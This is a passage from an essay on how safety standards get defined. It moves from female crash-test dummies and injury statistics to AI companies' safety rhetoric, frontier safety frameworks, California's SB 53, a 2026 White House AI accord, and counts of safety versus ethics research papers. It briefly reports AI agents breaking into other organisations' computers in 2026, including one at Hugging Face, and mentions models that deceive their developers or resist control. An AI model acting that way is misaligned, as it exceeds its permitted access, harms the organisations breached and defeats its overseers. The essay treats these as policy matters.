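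A carmaker may sell any car that passes the required crash tests, so the burden of proof again falls on people who think the tests neglect women. They have to use police and crash-investigation records, and their results depend heavily on which crashes they compare.

Forman and colleagues (2019), whose estimates are among the most alarming, studied belted front-seat occupants in frontal crashes. *Injury risks and crashworthiness benefits for females and males* (Brumbelow and Jermakian, 2021), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, tried to separate the effect of sex from those of the car and the crash. It repeated the analysis for "compatible" frontal crashes, in which the airbag had gone off and differences in vehicle size or weight could not have played a big role. Craig and colleagues used 22 years of crash data and included people in any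 seat, belted or not. A later IIHS study, *Comparison of male and female SUV-driver injury rates in similar crashes*, covers belted drivers in head-on crashes in 13 states. *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes* (Abrams and Bass, 2024) estimated the risk of death at particular ages.

The table gives the odds of injury for women as a multiple of the odds for men. For rare injuries, this multiple is close to the ratio of women's risk to men's. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

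| Study and comparison | Moderate injury or worse | Serious injury or worse | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forman and colleagues, frontal crashes | 2.4 | 1.7 | |
| Brumbelow and Jermakian, all frontal crashes | 3.1 | 1.9 | |
| Brumbelow and Jermakian, compatible frontal crashes | 2.2 | About 1* | |
| Craig and colleagues, frontal crashes | 1.46 | 1.16* | 0.82* |
| *Comparison of male and female SUV-driver injury rates*, head-on crashes | | 1.17 | |
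| Noh and colleagues, cars from 2010 to 2020 (risk, not odds) | | | 1.06 |
| Abrams and Bass, 25-year-olds in passenger cars, crashes from 2010 to 2020 (risk, not odds) | | | 1.12 |

Women probably face a higher risk of moderate injury in frontal crashes. The evidence on serious injury is weaker, and the difference in deaths seems small in recent cars. Craig and colleagues built 150 statistical models for different injuries and types of crash. Women did significantly worse in 39 of them and men in none. If sex made no difference, chance would produce about seven or eight significant results, split roughly evenly between the sexes. The models overlap, so their results are not independent, but 39 to none is hard to dismiss. A bigger weakness is that about 68% of the people in the data lacked at least one relevant piece of information, which the researchers filled in statistically.

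Part of the gap comes from what women drive. IIHS's *Vehicle choice, crash differences help explain greater injury risks for women* (2021) reports that about 70% of the women who crashed were in cars, compared with about 60% of the men. More than 20% of the men were in pickups, but less than 5% of the women. In side and rear collisions, men were also more likely to be driving the striking vehicle, which is the safer one to be in.

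Even if women's bodies are no more fragile than men's, women can have a higher injury rate because a larger share of them drive light vehicles. Suppose 4% of drivers in light vehicles and 2% of those in heavy ones are injured in a crash, regardless of sex. If 80% of women and 60% of men drive light vehicles, the injury rate is 3.6% for women and 3.2% for men, which makes women's risk an eighth higher.

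An engineer who wants to know whether the dummy is at fault should therefore compare similar vehicles in similar crashes. Even then, IIHS found that women were more than two and a half times as likely as men to suffer a moderate leg injury. But a regulator who wants to reduce women's injuries also needs the unadjusted figures, because vehicle choice explains part of the gap but doesn't make it acceptable. If the injuries of a woman in a small car had more to do with the pickup that hit her than with her sex, the remedy might be to make heavy vehicles less dangerous to light ones, which a female dummy wouldn't achieve.

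Officials can also make evidence sound firmer than it is. NHTSA announced the study by Craig and colleagues as research "proving that women are at higher risk of injury". The study concludes that women "may have elevated injury odds", depending on the injury and the crash.

### Who has to act

In the early 1960s, American carmakers mostly blamed crashes on drivers, or "the nut behind the wheel". The lawyer Ralph Nader attacked this view in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). He drew attention to the "second collision", in which the people inside the car hit the steering column, dashboard or windscreen after the car itself has hit something. A careless driver may cause the crash, but the car's designer has a lot of influence over how badly people are hurt in it.

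If drivers are the problem, the remedy is education and policing, which cost carmakers little, but if car design is also part of the problem, carmakers have to pay to change it. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and its president apologised to a Senate subcommittee in 1966. Later that year Congress gave the federal government the power to set safety standards for cars.

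A regulator can also delay a change without opposing it. NHTSA has been working with the manufacturer Humanetics on an advanced female dummy called THOR-05F for more than ten years. *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update* (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2026) dates the first three prototypes to 2015–2018. Crash simulations in a rear seat then damaged the dummy's chest and broke sensors, so engineers redesigned it. NHTSA has since analysed more than 570 tests of the new version and found no problem with its consistency.

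In November 2025, the US Department of Transportation announced in *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils Design* that it was releasing the specifications for a new female crash test dummy. The dummy has more than 150 sensors and can take three times as many injury measurements as current ones. Its shape is based on women's bodies, but Consumer Reports points out that it again represents a woman at the fifth percentile for size.

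Carmakers can now buy the dummy but don't have to use it. NHTSA still has to finish setting the dummy's injury limits and seating procedures, test it in a range of current vehicles, and issue a final rule. The NBC News headline *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies* was premature. According to the article, the dummy was not expected in new-car safety tests until 2027 or 2028. The equivalent dummy for side impacts is further behind because its chest has needed two redesigns. NHTSA is still gathering data on whether it needs a dummy of an average woman.

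The timetable may slip again. PRIA's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026) reports that in August 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying its updated crashworthiness ratings by two years, which could also delay the female dummy's use in them. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that by December 2024 NHTSA had not completed 19 of the 57 rules Congress had ordered in three laws since 2012. Its staff has since fallen from a peak of 790 to 554.

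The Trump administration presented the dummy as support for its position that there are only two sexes. Many feminists who have campaigned for better crash tests for women would reject that position but can want the same dummy for different reasons.

### Does it matter who wrote the definition?

Someone could accept this account of how power shapes standards but deny that it shows any standard is wrong. Carmakers had a selfish reason to blame drivers, but drunk and reckless drivers do cause crashes. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a claim just because of where it came from.

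Reformers' motives aren't evidence for or against their claims either. Humanetics' *The Turning Point for Inclusive Automotive Safety* welcomes the new female dummy, which the company stands to make money from, but that doesn't make it a bad dummy. Nader's book opened with an attack on the handling of the Chevrolet Corvair, but in 1972 NHTSA reported that the early Corvair had handled at least as well as some comparable cars. The evidence from cars and crashes suggests that Nader was too hard on the Corvair but right about the second collision.

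Still, the origin of a standard can affect how much to trust it. If the people who set it would have made the same choice whether or not it protected everyone, their choice is no evidence that it does. Designers who base a safety test on a man's body because they have data on men would do so whether or not the results applied to women. Learning this should make people less confident that the test protects women, though it doesn't show that the test fails them.

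To show that, researchers would have to check whether cars that do well in the test also protect the people it represents badly. IIHS has partly done this. In compatible frontal crashes, a good rating in one of its frontal tests lowered the odds of most injuries for both sexes. Women benefited more than men, except for leg injuries, where the benefit was similar. This is strong evidence that traditional crash tests are useful to women, though a different test might help them more. The best way to find out would be to develop belts and seats using a realistic female dummy and see whether women's injuries fall without men's rising. NHTSA is planning similar experiments on restraints, though only in laboratories and computer models.

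Similar evidence can show that a standard overlooks an important harm. A test meant to prevent disabling injuries fails at that purpose if it ignores whiplash, no matter who designed it.

Evidence of this type is less useful for setting the threshold and deciding who has to pay, because those choices are partly about fairness. People can object to such a choice because of who made it. For example, people who had no say in a limit on local pollution can object to being left out even if they would have chosen the same limit, and more air measurements would not answer that objection.

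### Can public participation fix it?

One remedy is to give the people at risk a say. US agencies already have to invite public comments on most new rules, and anyone can send one, but it helps to have paid staff. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Covington, says the industry will continue to have "meaningful opportunities to influence vehicle-safety policy", including by taking part in rulemaking. NHTSA (2026) extended a comment period on automatic braking by 30 days at the request of a carmakers' association. A petition from carmakers also led to the recent revision of the small female crash-test dummy's chest jacket and spine.

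None of this is improper. Engineers who use a dummy every week are likely to notice if its chest jacket fits badly. But in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied more than 30 federal rules and found that agencies tended to change their rules to suit comments from business but not from other groups. Business comments might sometimes have been better informed, though that would also reflect who can afford to gather the information.

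Outsiders do sometimes succeed. A woman injured in a crash led a campaign for better female dummies, and a House of Representatives committee told NHTSA to make its frontal tests equitable for male and female drivers. These efforts put pressure on the agency, but they came decades after it adopted the male reference body.

The timing matters because officials usually publish a draft rule after they have chosen the dummy and the injuries to measure. Commenters can then argue about the threshold, but they have much less chance of changing the dummy or the list of injuries. Asking people earlier would help. Nurses, for example, might explain that a broken ankle can end the career of someone who works standing up, which an engineer concerned with threats to life could overlook. They would be less help with technical choices such as how stiff the dummy's ribs should be.

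Participation also gives power to whoever runs it, because they choose who takes part, decide what can be discussed and write up what was said. A panel of twenty drivers might include no one who is very short, pregnant or over 70, and its members may disagree about whether to spend money on protecting ankles or necks. A regulator can make this less arbitrary by paying people for their time, publishing how it chose them, and giving reasons when it rejects their advice. People who were not invited would then at least know what to object to and whom to ask for an answer.

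## How AI companies and governments define safety

For years AI companies faced no equivalent of the crash tests that regulators design for cars, so the people who built a model also decided which losses counted, where to set the threshold and what evidence was good enough. Legislators have begun to intervene, but California's law on the largest models still lets a company write its own rules, as long as it publishes and follows them.

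### What three companies wrote

De and colleagues studied how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write about safety. They chose them for the market share of their chatbots, and left out Microsoft because most of its documents were for business customers. They searched each company's website for pages containing any of seven words: harm, trust, safety, transparency, accountability, mitigation and responsibility. They took 25 documents per company, 75 in all, and finished collecting by July 2025. Thirty-eight were updates (such as news of a policy change or a new committee), 28 were opinion pieces, and nine were help pages or research.

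The researchers used critical discourse analysis, which treats language as a way of exercising power. Analysts label each passage by topic and rhetorical strategy, then look for what the whole collection takes for granted or leaves out. This can show that a company keeps describing itself as humanity's steward, but not whether the company behaves like one or whether readers believe it.

The first of the study's six findings is that the companies spread responsibility widely. They promise safeguards, call on governments to act, and expect users to obey usage policies, report problems and avoid trusting a model too much. They are much vaguer about accountability. In one passage that mentions it, Google lists the rules and standards it has helped to shape, including the EU's AI Act, without saying who would face consequences if a product hurt someone.

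Second, the companies link safety to their own committees and policies, and accept outside regulation within limits. Anthropic wants rules to be "as surgical as possible" because it fears that burdensome rules would discredit the effort to prevent catastrophes. Google warns that badly designed liability law could make the wrong people liable or even make products less safe.

Third, they describe a wide range of risks, from biased answers to bioweapons and models that deceive their developers. They address these risks by repeatedly testing a model, releasing it, watching how people use it and improving it.

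The other findings are about style. The companies claim authority through expertise. OpenAI, for instance, argues that it can't guide society through advanced AI by policy work alone and must also be at the front of the technology. That would make building powerful AI a qualification for overseeing it. The companies also present safety as global and never finished. OpenAI explains why it releases systems gradually by writing, "There is a limit to what we can learn in a lab." De and colleagues think such statements leave room for failures.

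Finally, the companies rely on comparisons. Anthropic likens its tests to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and test flights for new aircraft. Google gives the example of a robot barista that is told to deliver coffee as fast as possible and throws the cup. The aircraft comparison is too favorable to the companies, because an aircraft maker cannot sell a new airliner until a government agency has certified it.

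### How far the study reaches

The finding on accountability is the strongest because it matters under any definition of safety. Even someone who cares only about catastrophes would want to know who would be held responsible for one.

The search terms partly explain some of the other findings. A page could qualify by mentioning "responsibility" or "mitigation" without the word "safety", so these themes were likely to appear. De and colleagues chose the terms because they started from a broad idea of safety. The study is therefore better evidence of how companies present themselves as trustworthy than of what they mean by "safe".

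The collection also mixes old and new texts. OpenAI's statement that its main duty is to humanity comes from its 2018 charter, and the robot barista comes from a 2019 Google white paper, years before either company had a public chatbot. A study of this kind can't show which positions the companies still hold.

De and colleagues see a risk that Anthropic's invitations to outside collaborators strengthen the company's authority while it resists real oversight. They may be right, but a company that refused to collaborate would look worse, so the wording of the invitations is not enough to settle the question. The company's conduct is better evidence. In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed California's bill on frontier AI while it was still before the legislature, which suggests that the company does not resist regulation in general, although the bill was of the narrow kind it had asked for.

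De and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only three firms and only public documents, and that other researchers might code the passages differently.

De and colleagues built on studies of social media, adapting their search terms from a 2022 study of how platforms present safety by Rosalie Gillett, who interviewed the Tinder users, and her colleagues. Also in 2022, Julia DeCook and colleagues read the policies of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube and found that the platforms mostly understood harm as spectacular physical violence. The platforms tried to stop users from being harmful instead of changing designs that made harm easier. De and colleagues summarise this literature as showing that the platforms' idea of safety was often tied to surveillance and profit.

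### What triggers a safeguard

AI companies commit to little in their general statements about safety and to more in their frontier safety frameworks, the published policies on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025. METR had introduced the idea of such frameworks two years earlier.

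Under Anthropic's framework, for example, the company tests whether a new model is close to having a specified capability, such as giving significant help to someone with a basic science education who wants to make and use a biological weapon. If it is, the company must protect the model better against theft and block dangerous requests. Nine of the twelve companies also set conditions for holding back a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

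A safety test's result depends on what testers compare the model with. OpenAI asks how much help a model gives a novice beyond the tools available in 2021. If companies used today's tools as the baseline instead, each could argue that its model adds little to what its rivals already offer, and the danger could grow step by step without any model crossing a threshold. Meta asks whether frontier AI would "uniquely enable" an attack, which might allow the same argument.

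Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover biological or chemical weapons, and about as many cover cyberattacks. Six cover AI that automates AI research. Only two, from Nvidia and Cohere, list discrimination.

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI closely tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either sudden or irreversible. Biased lending fails at least the requirement that the harm be new, because banks discriminated long before AI. OpenAI can also say that it deals with bias through its rules on how models should behave. But because the framework leaves bias out, no bias test result, however bad, would stop a release under it.

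The two exceptions are weaker than they look. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, lists outputs that lead to illegal discrimination alongside insecure code. Nvidia lists discrimination "at scale" beside weapons of mass destruction. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) explain in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* that Nvidia derives its principles from human rights and law, and wants engineers to be able to compare different kinds of risk on one scale. But Nvidia was not developing any frontier models at the time, so the listing put little burden on it. Neither company's framework has the usual type of capability thresholds, possibly for good reason, since a model does not have to be powerful to discriminate.

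Nvidia's scale shows how much a definition can hide in a formula. It scores each hazard from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability),

where a hazard scores higher if it is harder to detect or predict. Suppose a hiring model discriminates often (4), with permanent effects (2) that build up gradually (0.5), and the fault is hidden (2) but confined to one place (0.5). Its score is 4 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 25. A pathogen attack that is very unlikely (1), permanent (2), instantaneous (2), easy to detect (0.5) and random (2) scores 1 × 4 × 2.5 = 10.

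The formula rates the hiring model as the greater risk because it has no term for how many people are hurt or how badly. Nvidia probably didn't intend that ranking. Simkin and colleagues also give disinformation a score of 49 in a sample assessment, but no combination of the scores in their table produces 49.

According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), most companies score close to zero on commitments to look for risks nobody has identified yet. Some commitments have grown weaker between versions, and without a record of the changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether the changes were justified. Both problems matter even if safety means only preventing catastrophes.

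### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Some of this is now law. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take steps to prevent mass casualties and very costly damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53. The law, as quoted by METR, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers catastrophic risk. New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

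| Text | Size of harm | How it has to come about |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Mainly through biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI that improves itself |
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage | Mainly through weapons, attacks on infrastructure, or serious crimes by a model with little human oversight |
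| SB 53, signed in 2025 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | In one incident, through weapons, cyberattacks or crimes without human oversight, or a model's escape from control |
| RAISE Act, as first passed in 2025 | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | Through weapons, or crimes by a model without meaningful human involvement |

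These numbers determine which dangers a developer has to plan for. They do not permit it to cause 50 deaths. California also requires developers to report some smaller events, such as a loss of control that injures one person.

The words "one incident" matter as much as the number. If a model contributed to 1,000 separate accidents that killed five people each, none would count as a catastrophe under SB 53, despite the 5,000 deaths. A chatbot that encouraged 60 users to kill themselves, one at a time, would also fall outside the definition. California addressed that danger separately. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed a law that requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. The legislature has in effect followed Yudkowsky's advice to deal with different problems under different names, which works as long as legislators also pass laws for the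 problems SB 53 leaves out.

Official documents without legal force have covered a wider range of harms. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in 2022, made "safe and effective systems" the first of its five principles. Wang (2024) argues in *Contesting AI Safety* that the Blueprint applies conventional safety science to harms from a system's ordinary use, including discrimination, while SB 1047 was mainly about rare disasters. A model could therefore meet either standard and fail the other. The contrast is real, but Wang slightly overstates it, because the Blueprint made protection from discrimination a separate, second principle rather than part of safety.

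The 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues sorts risks into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks from wide adoption of AI. The last group includes lost jobs and the erosion of people's ability to think and choose for themselves. Neither would count under SB 53 at any scale. The discrimination described in the Blueprint appears in none of the three groups.

### The standards of older industries

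Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, think these definitions are too lax as well as too narrow. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* they argue that older safety-critical industries start with a level of risk that society has accepted, and make engineers show that a system stays below it. They say AI companies and AI safety organisations have replaced this with vaguer tests of their own, and justify them by citing an arms race and speculative threats to human existence. Khlaaf and West call this "safety revisionism". They worry most about armed forces adopting general-purpose models based on such tests.

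Older safety standards in nuclear power and aviation set strict numerical targets for risk. Under a goal that the US nuclear regulator adopted in 1986, a power plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying suddenly in an accident. Aviation regulators want any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. At that rate, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would have one such accident from a given cause about every 20 years. The frontier AI frameworks mostly describe what a model can do, and do not commit the company to a maximum probability of disaster.

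AI companies can reply that aircraft engineers have decades of data on how parts fail, but nobody can measure the chance that a chatbot helps a terrorist. A figure such as one in a billion would be invented and can mislead people more than having no figure at all. Some of the frameworks' thresholds are also cautious, since they apply before anyone has been hurt.

A company that cannot estimate its product's risk has good reason not to publish a number, but that uncertainty does not justify releasing the product. An aircraft maker that could not estimate how often its wings would fail would not get permission to fly. Khlaaf and West are right that older industries generally put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. Their argument is strongest for weapons and power grids, where regulators already have standards that an AI component could be made to meet. It is less useful for a general chatbot,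 because there is no agreement on how much risk society accepts from one.

### From safety to security

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the new name would help protect citizens from people who wanted to use AI against them, but that the institute's work would not change.

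If Kyle was right on the second point, the government changed the institute's name more than its work. The new name does not fit perfectly either, because the institute still funds research on keeping AI systems under human control, a problem that may not involve an attacker.

The American change was more openly political. In 2023 President Biden signed an order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. Wang notes that safety in the order seemed to cover everything from civil rights and lost jobs to biosecurity. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. In March, *Wired* reported that new instructions to the US AI Safety Institute's research partners left out "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", and called for reducing "ideological bias". In June the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary,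 said officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre would study "demonstrable" risks, again chiefly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and resist burdensome regulation of American companies abroad.

The two governments gave different reasons. Britain wanted to focus on the gravest dangers, whereas the Trump administration saw much of what the old institute stood for as a threat to free speech and business. Their lists of dangers ended up similar to each other and to the companies' own. This may be because these really are the worst dangers, or because governments rely heavily on the companies for expertise and access to models, but the lists alone aren't enough to tell which.

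The Trump administration later moved back towards checking models. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes a June 2026 order that introduced new cybersecurity measures and a voluntary review of the most capable models before release. The order's title referred to "innovation and security".

### What the auditors will audit

In 2026, several companies' AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.

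Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
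3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that it makes self-regulation Washington's official response to the failures. Trump presented the accord as proof that an industry divided over safety can still govern itself. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start".

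The accord had no dates at first. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government's new AI task force told companies in October to report incidents. On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed a timetable, set out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

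Each auditor may therefore start work a month before there is a standard to audit against. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards together, so the companies will have a large part in writing the standards they are audited against. Companies also choose their own financial auditors, but those auditors apply accounting rules that the companies did not write.

As of early December 2026, the White House's statement is the best guide to what the standards will cover. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the stated aim "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This is a sensible priority after a year of break-ins, and it is more concrete than most definitions of safety. An auditor can check whether a company records what its agents do, whether an alarm goes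 off when an agent leaves its test environment, and whether somebody responds.

It is also a narrow question. Suppose an employer tells an AI agent to sort job applications, and the agent, using only the files the employer gave it, rejects people with foreign names. Every control could work perfectly, and the auditor would have no reason to look at the rejections. Engineers would call this verification without validation, because nobody asks whether the controls guard against the right things. Companies could add rules against discrimination to their standards in January, but the accord does not require it.

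### What human rights would add

A few days before the accord, Domino and Weedon (2026) criticised this way of thinking in *Who Is AI Risk For?*. They argue that people treat risk as an objective property of a model, when somebody has chosen which risks to name, measure and deal with. Technical language hides that choice, so discussion turns to safeguards and away from rights, accountability and remedy.

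One of Domino and Weedon's examples is the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. News reports described a "rogue" agent and "out-of-control AI". But a team at OpenAI had noticed an agent from the same experiment reaching the internet in May, and an outside investigation described several human decisions that contributed to the break-in, although it did not examine how the company was governed. Domino and Weedon argue convincingly that talk of a rogue machine draws attention away from the people who set up the test.

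Their other example is the US government's restriction of two Anthropic models in June 2026. Officials feared that users could bypass the safeguards to carry out cyberattacks, which Anthropic disputed. The government gave no clear process or standard of evidence, and later lifted the restrictions. This was a failure of fair procedure, and someone concerned only with catastrophic risk could object to it just as strongly.

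A human-rights approach may not change which harms come first. Under the United Nations' guiding principles for business, adopted in 2011, companies that cannot address every harm at once should begin with the most severe, judged by how grave they are, how many people they affect and whether they can be put right. An engineered pandemic would rank very high on all three. Domino and Weedon object to the dominance of "imagined future catastrophes", but the right to life also covers people who might die in such a catastrophe.

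The principles clearly add a responsibility to remedy harm. A company that has caused harm is supposed to help put it right, and people should have somewhere to complain. The accord requires companies to fix the problems that their teams and auditors find, which in practice means repairing a control. If an AI agent breaks into an organisation's computers, the accord gives that organisation no right to an explanation, compensation or a copy of the auditor's findings.

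## Whose harms AI safety research and testing count

An auditor can test an AI system only for harms that somebody has learned to measure. Researchers present much of their work on measuring harms at academic conferences, so conference papers give some idea of which harms future audits will be able to detect.

Silva and Oduro collected 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. About 77% came from machine-learning conferences, 21% from language-technology conferences, and the rest from three small conferences on ethics and society.

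A language model read each paper's title and abstract and classified the paper as ethics, safety, reliability, or general machine learning. It kept the 8,374 papers classified as ethics or safety. A second version of the model read those abstracts more closely, dropped papers in which ethics or safety was only a side issue, and recorded the methods, evidence and harms in the rest.

Silva and Oduro set out three expectations in advance and stated what would count against each:

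1. Research on racial harm would stay out of the conferences where safety papers appear. A rise in such research at the machine-learning and language conferences, alongside safety, would contradict this.
2. Safety researchers would rely on measurements of models. The expectation would fail if they used evidence from participants, audits or systems in use nearly as often as ethics researchers.
3. Researchers would describe racial harm as bias, and not as a safety problem, even when a safety measure caused it. Papers that described it in safety terms would count against this.

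They concluded that all three held.

| | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in 2020 | 34 | 318 |
| Papers in 2025 | 1,282 | 1,213 |
| All papers, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 4,226 |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Use automated metrics | 94% | 69% |
| Use data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Study systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Name Black communities | 0 papers | 77 papers |

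Safety papers grew from 0.5% of accepted papers to 6.4%, and overtook ethics papers in 2025. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and six of those mention it only as a column in a dataset. The study found 254 papers with a real focus on race. Of these, 55% appeared at the three ethics conferences, and only three described racial harm in safety terms.

### Who stands for humanity

The three expectations come from the work of the Jamaican writer and philosopher Sylvia Wynter. In a 2003 essay, she argues that societies rely on a description of what a human being is, and that this description serves some people better than others. Christian Europe defined people by their relation to God. The modern West made rationality the test of being human, and its colonisers and slaveholders used that test to class Black and Indigenous people as less than human.

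Wynter calls the figure at the centre of the modern description "Man", who is roughly a white, middle-class Western man. Wynter says he is "overrepresented" because people treat him as the human being in general. They then assume that whatever protects Man protects humanity. The midsize male crash-test dummy is a fairly literal example, since its designers used one kind of body to represent all drivers.

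Silva and Oduro think the scope of AI safety similarly determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as bias. They quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. When an interviewer asked him about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

A defender of Tegmark could point out that extinction would kill Black people too, so preventing it protects everyone. But if only threats to the whole species count as "existential", then no harm to part of it does, however terrible, and even the Atlantic slave trade would not have qualified. The defender can accept this and still hold that harms that aren't existential can be worth preventing.

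The paper counts are harder to connect to Wynter's theory. Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on whose harm is at stake rather than how severe it is. Their counts fit that conclusion, but they also fit another explanation, that safety researchers write about software and seldom name any group of people. About 37% of the safety abstracts describe no harm at all. Counting how often safety papers name women, children or disabled people would help to distinguish the two explanations. Wynter would probably answer that writing about "users" or "humanity" without saying who they are is how Man gets overrepresented.

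### How much the definitions decide

Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition of safety, taken largely from companies' frontier safety frameworks. Under their rules, a study of social bias in a language model counted as ethics unless its authors treated bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. They acknowledge that this partly guarantees that research on race will count as ethics, so they say they rely on three measures that don't depend on how studies are classified.

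One of those measures, how often safety papers mention race, depends on how papers are classified. If the rules move most papers about bias out of the safety class, few of the remaining safety papers will mention race. The location and vocabulary of race-focused papers are better measures, though a paper about racial bias can hardly avoid the word "bias".

The contrast between 11% and 78% has a similar problem. The ethics class is defined as research on harm to people and groups. When coding the abstracts, the model also ignored generic "harmful content" and mentions of catastrophic risk alone, so a paper about stopping a pandemic that could kill millions might count as not mentioning harm to people.

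Counting such papers would not close the gap, because only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about the dangers that dominate public argument. Of these, 14 are on models that scheme or deceive, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities, two on controlling models that might resist, and one on biological risk. If all 28 counted as mentioning harm to people, the share of safety papers that do so would rise from 11.3% to at most 12.6%. Other papers may mention catastrophe as a motive.

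This figure complicates the charge that concern about catastrophe crowds out work on other harms. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers deal with interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming or alignment training. Some researchers no doubt chose those topics because they fear a catastrophe, but others may just want a chatbot that is harder to trick. The sample leaves out workshops, preprints and company reports, where researchers publish a lot of work on dangerous capabilities.

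The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, and their share of all accepted papers stayed roughly level, although it was down to 4.2% at the machine-learning and language conferences in 2025. Race-focused ethics papers increased from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, or from 0.24% to 0.34% of all accepted papers. The number of safety papers grew far faster.

The coding was more reliable for some labels than others. Silva and Oduro had a model from a different developer recode samples of the papers, and they report the agreement as Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.91 for whether an abstract names Black communities and 0.70 for whether it mentions harm to people. It was only 0.46 for whether safety or ethics was central enough to keep the paper, partly because most papers passed that test and kappa drops when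 one answer is much more common.

One of the two researchers then reviewed 131 cases where the models disagreed, and agreed with the original labels in 73% of them. This check can't catch mistakes that both models made, or anything discussed only in the body of a paper. But the count was eight papers out of 2,182, so only very large errors could be hiding a substantial body of safety research on race.

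### A broad field or a closed community

Whether AI safety research has "overtaken" ethics research depends heavily on what counts as safety. Roytburg and Miller used long lists of safety and ethics terms to sort papers, and counted robustness and explainability as safety. By that definition, the two fields were about the same size between 2020 and 2025, with 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics. Silva and Oduro compared labels for 4,317 papers that appeared in both their study and Roytburg and Miller's. They agreed with most of the ethics labels, but classed as safety only 27% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled safety.

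Roytburg and Miller also found that a small number of people connect the two camps. About 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between them. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations that stayed within a single camp rose from 83% to 91%. Yet about half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both lists, so many researchers evidently take an interest in the other camp's subjects without writing papers with its members.

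One reason may be what Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. Some engineers complain that a demand for justice or inclusion gives them nothing definite to build. Researchers on the other side complain that safety work takes money and attention from people AI already harms.

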